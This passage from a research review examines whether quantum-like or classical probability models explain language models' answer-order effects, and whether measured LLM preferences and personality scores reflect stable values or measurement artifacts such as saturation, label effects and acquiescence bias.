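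The quantum model's advantage disappeared on Zhu and colleagues' own weather data, where the Bayesian sampler had a BIC of 1607 and the quantum sequential sampler 1610. Huang and colleagues suggest that people can think about familiar weather events together, which would make interference unnecessary. They also note that Zhu and colleagues' participants typed their answers, which encourages rounding, and judged the same events repeatedly. An experiment that used the same response method for familiar and unfamiliar topics could distinguish between these explanations.

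## Which account fits language models better?

The two approaches predict people's judgments about equally well. For language models, part of the dispute is already settled, because a classical description of the model's answers always exists. That description is the model's own program, which runs on an ordinary computer, calculates probabilities from the preceding text and picks tokens using ordinary random numbers.

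That description contains billions of numbers, so it is useless as a theory of judgment. We don't yet know which model with only a few adjustable numbers best predicts answers it wasn't fitted to. It could be a quantum formula, even though the program that produces the answers is classical.

### The QQ equality on Qwen3-4B

Kang tested the QQ equality on a language model that could see its earlier answers, and found no previous test of this kind in a search that ended in July 2026. The test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from older surveys, including the Clinton and Gore pair. Three more were older pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised the originals. The other five were new.

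A pollster needs hundreds of respondents to learn how often each combination of answers occurs, but Kang needs only three readouts of the model's answer probabilities for each question order. One is for the first question, and the other two are for the second question, after Kang has written a yes or a no to the first into the conversation. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the joint distribution. For example, a model might say yes to A with probability 0.6, then yes to B with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. The probability of "yes, then no" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability of "no, then yes" is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the two answers disagree 18% of the time. Kang repeats the steps with B first and counts the equality as satisfied if the two disagreement rates are within two percentage points of each other.

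The 13 survey and name-swapped pairs used A and B as answer labels. Kang ran these pairs with the labels assigned both ways and averaged the results. The new pairs used "Yes" and "No".

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Violated the QQ equality | 13 of 18 |
| Satisfied the QQ equality | 5 of 18 |
| Saturated | 17 of 18 |
| Verdict changed when the labels were swapped | 4 of 13 |
| Showed residual contextuality | 0 of 18 |

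Two of the 18 pairs were too close to the boundary for Kang to rule residual contextuality in or out.

The violations are equally strong evidence against the projective model and its simplest classical alternative, symmetric repetition. More general quantum instruments and uneven repetition can both violate the equality.

One of the new pairs shows how both simple models can fail. Two people apply for the same software job. Candidate K has a two-year employment gap, and Candidate L has changed jobs five times in six years. Asking about K first lowered the probability that the language model would interview L by 56 points, while the answer about K was the same in both orders. These figures fit a language model that always says yes to K. The projective model would then predict no effect on L, because an answer given with certainty leaves the belief unchanged. If the language model tended to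 repeat its previous answer, a yes to L would have become more likely. The result is easier to explain if the language model was comparing two applicants for the same job.

### A satisfied equality that the projective model can't explain

The pair that Kang labels s1-07 satisfied the equality despite large order effects.

| | Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
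| A asked first | 38.7% | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| B asked first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The yes rate for both questions is 38.7% when A comes first and zero when B comes first. But the two answers always match, so the disagreement rate is zero in both orders. The pair therefore satisfies the equality and, like any pair that does, has no residual contextuality.

Kang concludes that the satisfied equality doesn't show that a projective model could produce the whole table. A short calculation shows that none could. As before, let S be the belief and let A and B be the projectors for the two "yes" answers. When A comes first, nobody says yes to A and then no to B, so BAS = AS. Nobody says no to A and then yes to B either, so B(1 − A)S = 0. Adding the two gives

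BS = BAS + B(1 − A)S = AS.

The vectors BS and AS are therefore the same length, so A and B must have the same yes rate when each comes first. But the observed rates are 38.7% and zero. A model that always repeats its first answer reproduces the table exactly.

Even the 38.7% isn't a stable property of the model. Kang's separate results for the two labellings imply yes rates for A of about 68% and 9%.

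### Why saturation undermines the test

Kang calls a pair saturated if more than half of its readouts give one answer a probability above 99%. For such a pair, a change in context has almost no visible effect unless it moves the model across the boundary between the two answers, which reverses the model's answer. The size of a violation then depends mainly on how close the model was to the boundary, so we can learn little from it about the process that moved the model.

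Saturation alone can also determine whether a pair satisfies the equality. If the answer to A is always yes, the two answers disagree exactly when the answer to B is no. Any order effect on B then changes the disagreement rate by the same amount and violates the equality. In three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality, the two order effects added up to less than one percentage point, so there was almost no order effect for the equality to explain.

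Averaging over the labels can also hide large differences between labellings. The average difference in disagreement was 18.2 points for both the Clinton–Gore and the Blair–Brown pairs, which looks like a successful replication. But the Clinton–Gore figure combines −56 points under one labelling with +92 under the other, while the Blair–Brown figure combines +36 with zero.

A technical fault probably didn't cause the saturation. Tokens other than the two answers never received more than about two ten-millionths of the probability, and sampled answers matched the readouts in Kang's spot checks. Strong opinions can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the labels changed the order effects or the difference in disagreement by more than 30 points in eight of the 13 pairs. Training a model to follow instructions may also make its answers more decisive, but Kang's experiment doesn't test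 this.

When the model was asked to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey, seven of the eight pairs tested were still saturated, and six violated the equality. This may be partly due to the wording, since a model that always gives the majority's answer is doing what the prompt asks. To produce a survey-like spread of answers, it would have to imitate a different respondent each time.

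### Incoherent probabilities in older models

Before Kang's test, the best evidence for a classical account of language models came from probability judgments. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, such as "cold" and "rainy" weather in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, as Costello and Watts had done with people.

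All four models' sums deviated from zero in the same way as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted probabilities stayed close to zero, and the deviation grew with each extra added term. Both the noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict this pattern. The larger model in each family was more coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least near 0% or 100%. The Bayesian sampler predicts this curve:

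variance = mean × (1 − mean) / *N* − a constant,

where *N* is the number of samples behind each judgment. The curve is weak evidence for the sampler in particular, since answers that average close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary under any model.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between the two classical models. Questions about conditional probabilities could have, but the study didn't include any. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because learning to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. They didn't fit a quantum model.

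No one seems to have refitted these models to newer language models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models in five families revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. The paper scores consistency by the correlation between expected and actual revisions, so a model that always revised by half as much as it should could still get a perfect score.

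### GPT-5 and the early quantum model

Imannezhad and colleagues liken GPT-5 to the projective model because its answers contain some single fallacies but almost no double ones. They didn't fit any competing models to the 43,134 answers.

A classical reasoner with small errors could produce the same pattern, as the Ohio and Missouri example showed. If the coherent chance of Trump winning both states is 66% and the answers vary around it with a standard deviation of four points, about 31% of them will exceed the 68% for Ohio and almost none will exceed the 91% for Missouri.

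GPT-5's other answers are hard to reconcile with the projective model. The probabilities GPT-5 gave for the four combinations of winners in two states added up to almost exactly 1. The projective model guarantees this if the two states are always considered in the same order. But the early quantum account of conjunction errors starts with the more likely event, so the order can differ between the four combinations. With the angles from the earlier Linda example, this rule makes the four probabilities add up to 1.43.

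The same sums are also a problem for the classical models built for people. In the noise model, four such judgments should add up to 1 + 2*d* on average, so *d* could be at most about 0.0005 for GPT-5. A *d* that small can't explain conjunction errors of even one point. GPT-5's short memory of its single-state answers is a more likely cause of those errors.

### Bell-type tests

Some researchers look for quantum-like behaviour with a test from physics. Take two pairs of alternative questions, *a* or *a*′ and *b* or *b*′, and score every answer as +1 or −1. If each answer is the same whichever question accompanies it, then

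*a*′*b*′ + *a*′*b* + *ab*′ − *ab* = *a*′(*b*′ + *b*) + *a*(*b*′ − *b*).

One of the brackets is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the average of the whole expression must lie between −2 and 2. This is a version of Bell's inequality. Quantum particles can reach about 2.83.

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to the phrase "The Animal Acts". The model chooses an animal and a sound, each from one of two pairs. The animal pairs are horse and bear or tiger and cat, and the sound pairs are growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. With 81 choices for each combination of pairs, ChatGPT scored 2.25 when the prompt encouraged imaginative answers and 3.09 when it didn't. Gemini scored 2.12 and 4 respectively, and 81 people had scored 2.42 in an earlier experiment. Aerts and colleagues conclude that the answers require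 a non-classical probability model.

A program can reach the maximum score of 4 using only general knowledge about animals, by answering "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows". The inequality assumes that the choice between snorting and meowing doesn't depend on which animals are available, but here it does. This is called *direct influence*, which means that the context changes the rate of an individual answer. The table shows ChatGPT's choices with the second prompt.

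| Choice | Rate in one context | Rate in the other | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, not bear | 53% with growls/whinnies | 84% with snorts/meows | 31 |
| Tiger, not cat | 78% with growls/whinnies | 4% with snorts/meows | 74 |
| Growls, not whinnies | 54% with horse/bear | 78% with tiger/cat | 23 |
| Snorts, not meows | 100% with horse/bear | 4% with tiger/cat | 96 |

Contextuality-by-Default corrects for direct influence by raising the limit of 2 by twice the sum of these shifts. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026) gives the formula for four questions. For ChatGPT, the shifts add up to about 2.25, so the limit becomes about 6.5, which is well above its score of 3.09 and above the highest possible score. The human data and ChatGPT's other results also fall well within their corrected limits.

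Aerts and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that excluding signals between distant places matters to physics, while they study how words acquire meaning in combination. That is a reasonable subject, but a classical program that reads "horse" before it chooses a sound also combines words in this way. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (2025) likewise warns against treating every effect of context as the stronger kind of contextuality.

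A larger study has a similar weakness. In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026), 32 models interpreted ambiguous words such as "bank" and "bat" in roles such as surgeon or bus driver. The score exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations of words and settings. But Agostino and colleagues compare the scores with the uncorrected limit of 2, which doesn't allow for the likely effect of a role on how a model reads a word.

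They also ran only ten trials per combination, and every model's scores clustered around 2. If the true score is 2, made up of four independently estimated correlations of 0.5, an estimate from ten trials has a standard error of about 0.55. Around half of the estimates would then exceed 2 by chance.

### Tests that correct for direct influence

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports contextuality that remains after correcting for direct influence. Five open-weight models filled in a missing "he" or "she" for someone such as a mechanic who had finished a repair. In some versions, a preceding sentence used a pronoun for someone else, such as the customer. That pronoun should reveal nothing about the mechanic, yet it changed the models' choices considerably. Kumar and colleagues classify 19% to 52% of sentence pairs as contextual,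 depending on the model.

The shifts in pronoun choice are well supported, but the classification isn't. Residual contextuality concerns how often two answers occur together, so a researcher has to measure their joint distribution. The formula in the paper multiplies the two separate rates instead. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the average answers in one order, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the averages in the other. The score as printed is

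|*x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂| − |*x*₁ − *y*₁| − |*x*₂ − *y*₂|,

and the first part can be rewritten using

*x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂ = *x*₁(*x*₂ − *y*₂) + *y*₂(*x*₁ − *y*₁).

Since the absolute values of *x*₁ and *y*₂ are never larger than 1, the first part can't exceed the sum of the other two, and the score can't be positive. The printed formula therefore can't have produced the reported percentages. The software may have calculated something else, but the result needs to be recomputed from measured joint distributions. Kang avoids multiplying separate rates because this assumes that the first answer has no effect on the second.

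The models may also have misunderstood the sentences. In a separate check with two options, they correctly identified who the missing pronoun referred to only 45% to 74% of the time. If a model interprets both pronouns as referring to the customer, repeating the first one is consistent with that reading.

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2025) studied BERT, an older model that predicts missing words. According to Kang's summary, they found contextuality on a large scale in sentences where the model had to work out what a word referred to. One of their two methods, Contextuality-by-Default, allows for direct influence. Their result is about the probabilities of missing words, which are quite different from a chat model's judgments or values.

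Tuan found no residual contextuality in two newer models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. The models judged invented business cases by answering two of four questions at a time: whether an action was permitted, whether it was risky, whether to escalate it, and whether the evidence was complete. In one insurance case, Gemma's score was 3.83, above the uncorrected limit of 2, but the shifts in its individual answers raised the limit to exactly 3.83. The corrected score was zero in all 16 combinations of model, case and prompt.

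These zeros are weak evidence about the models, because the models' answers hardly varied. Each pair of questions was asked 12 times in each condition. In 56 of the 64 resulting sets, neither answer changed across the 12 runs, and in the other eight only one did. Tuan proves that the score cannot be positive if either answer is constant. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 28% chance of not appearing in 12 independent runs, so some of this constancy may be due to the small sample.

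Even a well-measured positive result wouldn't show that a model is quantum-like, because a simple program could produce the same result. Suppose a program answers its first question by tossing a coin. If that question is about Clinton, the program repeats the answer for Gore, but if it is about Gore, the program gives the opposite answer for Clinton. Every yes rate is 50% in both orders, so there is no direct influence on the individual answers, but the disagreement rate is 0% in one order and 100% in the other. This is the largest residual contextuality possible with two questions. The program also violates the QQ equality, so the projective model can't describe it.

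### What a decisive comparison would need

No published experiment shows that a compact quantum model predicts a language model's answers better than a compact classical one. The evidence doesn't establish any one classical account either. Symmetric repetition fails on most of Kang's pairs, and the noise model and the Bayesian sampler have not been tested on recent models. Direct influence from the text can explain the Bell-type results, but it is too general to predict what a model will answer next.

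A better test would use questions on which the model is undecided. Researchers could keep only questions whose answers have probabilities between, say, 10% and 90% under both labellings, and choose them before looking at any order effects. They could also combine answers from many personas or models. Kang warns that violations in opposite directions can then cancel out, so researchers would also have to report results for each persona or model.

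The test should also use predictions on which the accounts differ. Suppose a model says yes to B 80% of the time in a fresh conversation. When asked B after A, it repeats its answer to A half the time and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh conversation. After a yes to A, it switches to no in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. After a no, it switches to yes in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. In the two-dimensional projective model, these two rates must be equal. Researchers can measure both by inserting a yes or a no to A into the conversation, even if the model would rarely give that answer. Projective models with more dimensions allow unequal rates, so their supporters would have to fix the number of dimensions in advance.

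Another test is to ask A, then B, then A again, since the projective model predicts that some answers to A will change. A language model can copy its first answer from the conversation, but researchers can delete that answer before asking again, which they can't do with a person's memory. Comparing results with and without the first answer visible would show how much of the consistency comes from copying.

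For probability judgments, researchers should let the classical models give less accurate answers to harder questions, which Huang and colleagues didn't do with their closest classical rival to the quantum sequential sampler. Researchers also need several wordings of each question to separate random variation from lasting incoherence, as Potash did in testing the law of total probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes another useful step, asking for related probabilities both in separate conversations and in a single one. An effect that appears only in separate conversations would point to inconsistent estimates, while one that depends on the order within a conversation would be a better candidate for a quantum explanation.

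All the models should have similar numbers of adjustable parameters and predict answers to questions that weren't used to fit them, ideally for a second language model too. Tests for residual contextuality would also need far more data than researchers have collected so far. In Tuan's simulations, even with 8,192 answers per context, the estimate had to exceed about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 to confirm that the true score was above 0.15.

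## Do elicited answers amount to stable preferences?

A model could have a lasting preference even if order, labels and wording affect its answers. To find out, researchers need a measurement that is both *reliable*, meaning it gives the same result when they repeat it or change something irrelevant, and *valid*, meaning it measures what they intend it to measure. If a model agrees with every statement, its answers are perfectly reliable but are not a valid measure of its values.

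### Fitting one scale to many choices

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from large sets of forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, then used the choices to give each state a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it.

They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*). The language model is assumed to choose as if it drew a value for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one:

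P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model chooses the first outcome 92% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

With few outcomes, researchers can compare every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) did this with 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times. Mazeika and colleagues' 510 outcomes would make almost 130,000 pairs. Their procedure therefore starts with a random selection of pairs, fits the utilities, and then asks about pairs whose utilities look close or that contain outcomes with few comparisons so far. It then repeats these steps.

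A fitted scale is useful only if it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models and four kinds of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting American policies. They asked about each sampled pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that picks the option labelled A both times counts as indifferent. The fitted utilities predicted the choices in held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. The lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and outcome type was 88.9%.

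The number of lives saved would predict many of the choices between religion outcomes. For every model, the three highest-rated outcomes each saved 1,000 people and the three lowest each saved one. The policies had no such numbers, but predictions about them were still 92.1% accurate. The models therefore ranked policies consistently, at least when the question always took the same form.

### Making an outcome better

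If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 100 "ladders", each consisting of a statement from Mazeika and colleagues' collection, three worse versions of it and three better ones. The model compares all seven versions with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair and in both orders. The share of times it chooses the ladder version should never fall as the version improves. For example, a series fails if the share drops from 50% for the original statement to 48% for the next better version.

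On average, 59.5% of these curves passed. The models chose the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two from the same ladder directly, but their choices against a third statement didn't always follow that order.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
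| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

The two columns run in almost opposite directions, which suggests a problem with the strict test. A model that chooses the ladder statement every time, however good or bad the version, passes because its curve never falls. Opus's average curves were very flat, so its high score may partly reflect saturation. The test can instead penalize the base model for tiny dips, because Ajayi and colleagues calculated its shares from token probabilities.

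The dips were mostly small. On average, the closest curve that never falls explained 93% of the variation. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that current models are less coherent than earlier work suggested, which is fair if coherence means keeping every step in order. Their results are also compatible with rough preferences that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones but not neighbouring versions of the same outcome.

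Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect, since the mid-sized Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model. Pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom and highest for questions about life and species, but these categories contain only one, three and four ladders, respectively.

### One ordering or several?

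Small dips could come from random variation around a single ranking, but cycles are harder to explain that way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When asked whom a driverless car should sacrifice, the model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

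Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models all the pairs from four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, who should be sacrificed, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The study tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if *i* beats *j* and *j* beats *k*, each at least half the time, then *i* should beat *k* at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Violations were more common than a single noisy scale would produce, even within a single wording and answer order.

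This rules out a single scale with equal noise for every item, but the Thurstonian model lets the noise differ between items. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 1, 0.5 and 0 and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The best outcome beats the middle one almost every time, the middle one beats the worst 60% of the time, and the best beats the worst only 69% of the time. These rates break the rule even though the outcomes have one clear ranking. But unequal noise can't produce the cycle with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

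Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent preference orderings and uses one of them for each choice. A mixture of orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The table shows the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering accounts for every choice and 2 if two orderings each account for half.

| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Which city is larger |
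|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |

People's answers to the moral dilemmas took 2.6 orderings to describe, which is unsurprising for a group with different opinions. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models' orderings come from the many authors and annotators behind the training data. But OLMo's answers about cities took almost five orderings to describe, even though the question had one right answer, so extra orderings can also reflect gaps in knowledge or different ways of guessing. The same could be true of some orderings in the moral dilemmas. The larger counts are also less certain, because the method recovered up to four orderings well from simulated data but did worse with five.

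### Prices that don't add up

A stricter test is whether one set of utilities fits answers to different kinds of questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, the study tests whether a model applies one consistent valuation, not whether it has preferences of its own.

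Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $260 for a plain room and $340 for a room with a view, and the hotel charges $200 and $250. The traveller would gain $60 from the plain room and $90 from the one with the view, so the room with the view should remain the better deal until its price rises by $30. Ford and colleagues also ask directly what price change would make the two rooms equally good deals. If the model replies that the room with the view would have to become $20 cheaper, its answers differ by $50 and favour different rooms.

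The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times, each time in a new conversation. They then gave each item a dollar value, choosing the values that best fit all the answers together. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
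| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

Each model answered for nine combinations of subject and user. In five of the models, a single set of values failed to fit the answers for any of the nine combinations, while in Qwen it failed for four. Qwen had the fewest clear failures but the largest hotel error. This would make sense if its answers varied more from call to call, which would make failures harder for the test to detect.

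The hotel errors can't be compared directly with the others. For each user, three room values had to fit 23 hotel answers, while 19 flight values had to fit 38 answers. With fewer values to adjust per answer, the same degree of inconsistency leaves a larger error.

The separate valuations and the direct comparisons disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of cases. The inconsistency therefore matters more when a program uses the dollar amounts than when it needs only the preferred option. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, whose stated prices also depend on how researchers ask.

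### What a forced choice hides

A forced choice hides how often a model would answer "equal" or "it depends" if those options were available. Mahajan and colleagues examined how allowing these neutral answers affects the match between *stated* and *revealed* preferences. They ranked the same 16 values once from answers to abstract questions about which value matters more (stated) and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas (revealed), then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

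When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between them varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, correlations rose substantially, to about 0.7 for Llama. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, many models had correlations near zero or below.

To see why the first change occurs, suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. If it is forced to choose between privacy and respect, it picks one, perhaps because of the option's label, and that pick counts as much as the firm preference. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the ranking, so firm preferences carry more weight. In the dilemmas, however, many models chose the neutral options so often that few decisive answers remained. A low correlation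 there may only mean that the ranking rests on too little data.

A model may have a preference even if it gives a neutral answer to an abstract question. "It depends" is a sensible reply when the choice is between privacy and truthfulness in general, and the model may still choose consistently once it knows the details. The neutral options also came third and fourth in every prompt, so a bias towards the end of the list could have inflated their share. Shuffling all four options would measure any such effect.

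Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into the system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Part of the gap may therefore come from how models apply abstract values to particular cases, which a better ranking wouldn't fix.

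### Agreeing with opposite statements

Rating scales have a different weakness, which is that some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists address this with reversed items. In a test of neuroticism, agreeing with the *forward* item "I worry about things" indicates a high level of the trait, while agreeing with the *reversed* item "I keep my cool" indicates a low level. A person who agrees strongly with both is probably agreeing out of habit.

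Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to separate the trait from the habit. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3:

trait = 3 + ½ (average forward rating − average reversed rating)

bias = ½ (average forward rating + average reversed rating) − 3

| Hypothetical respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
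|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Very calm | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Anxious, and tends to agree | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 |

A test with only forward items would give the very anxious respondent and the one who agrees with everything the same score.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire, along with questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk. Among people, average ratings of statements describing neuroticism and statements describing its opposite had a correlation of −0.82, because those who said they worried usually denied keeping their cool. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other. Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with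 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

The same bias can make a poor test look reliable. Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a score for how consistent the answers to different items are. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. On balanced tests, consistency fell to about zero. Across 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers.

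This pattern didn't depend on how the researchers collected the answers. With the open-weight models, they varied whether each item came in a fresh conversation or after earlier items, whether they recorded written answers or next-token readouts, and whether the scale ran forwards or backwards. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. The researchers tested the commercial models only in fresh conversations and recorded only their written answers.

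Across the tests that had both kinds of items, the average size of the bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 in the models, compared with 0.09 for the human average. That comparison understates how biased individual people are, because their habits of agreeing and disagreeing cancel out in the average. Compared with the median individual, the ten commercial models had about the same bias on two of the five personality traits and about twice as much on two others. The commercial models were less biased overall than the open-weight models (0.23 against 0.48).

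These results concern personality and risk, and may not apply to values. The usual correction for the PVQ-40 subtracts a model's average rating, which removes a general tendency to rate high or low but not a bias that varies from statement to statement.

### Reliable within a format, different across formats

Even after such corrections, two questionnaires can give similar results without predicting anything else. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open-weight models' results on value questionnaires with the replies the models were likely to give users. The study used 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier research had linked these replies to particular values using ratings from 681 people. For each value, Song and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities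 that a model assigned to the matching replies.

Two versions of the same value questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities was only about 0.3. For personality, the correlation was 0.77 between questionnaires and at most 0.26 between questionnaires and replies.

One reason may be that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 on average for questionnaire items, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to hide their purpose, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation in ratings explained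 by the intended trait or value fell from 49% to 24% in the personality questionnaire and from 53% to 43% in the value questionnaire, though the second drop could be due to chance. Some of the models' consistency therefore seems to come from recognising what a question is about.

In people, the two formats are related. Participants' questionnaire profiles helped to predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking. That makes the weak link in models more informative, but it doesn't show that the reply probabilities measure a model's real values. Replies linked to the same value received no more similar probabilities than replies grouped at random, so this measure may itself be unreliable. Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly with anything:

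highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.2, for instance, the limit is 0.38 even if both measure the same thing. The probability a model assigns to a fixed reply also depends on the reply's length and style. Correcting for length left a clear gap between the two formats, but style could still contribute to it.

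Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found another reason to doubt that questionnaires measure what they are designed to measure. They gave 45 questionnaires on subjects from values to well-being to 50 models, and a single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences in scores. Models at one end were more likely to endorse statements about inner experience, and models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Two models could therefore score differently on an empathy test mainly because one is more willing to describe itself as having feelings. This explanation is only partial, since six rated properties of the items, including social desirability and reference to inner experience, explained 22% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the dimension.

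### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether their fitted utilities, which predicted choices well, also affected the quality of a model's work. They told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompts came in pairs, with the sponsor offering to fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

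The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect the improvement.

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

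Promising outcomes the models preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. This held even when the gaps in utility were larger or the models could reason before writing essays. Promising harmful outcomes made their work worse, so they weren't ignoring what was promised. Appeals for effort improved their work, which shows that they had room to do better.

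A small effect remains possible, since the judges' panel tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs and the 95% interval for the win rate on the remaining pairs runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, or tried equally hard for any acceptable cause. The experiment had no human group, so we don't know whether people would write a better translation for a cause they rank higher. The experiment does show that a utility scale can predict a model's choices between outcomes without predicting how hard the model works to bring those outcomes about.

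## What do context effects mean for behavioural evaluations?

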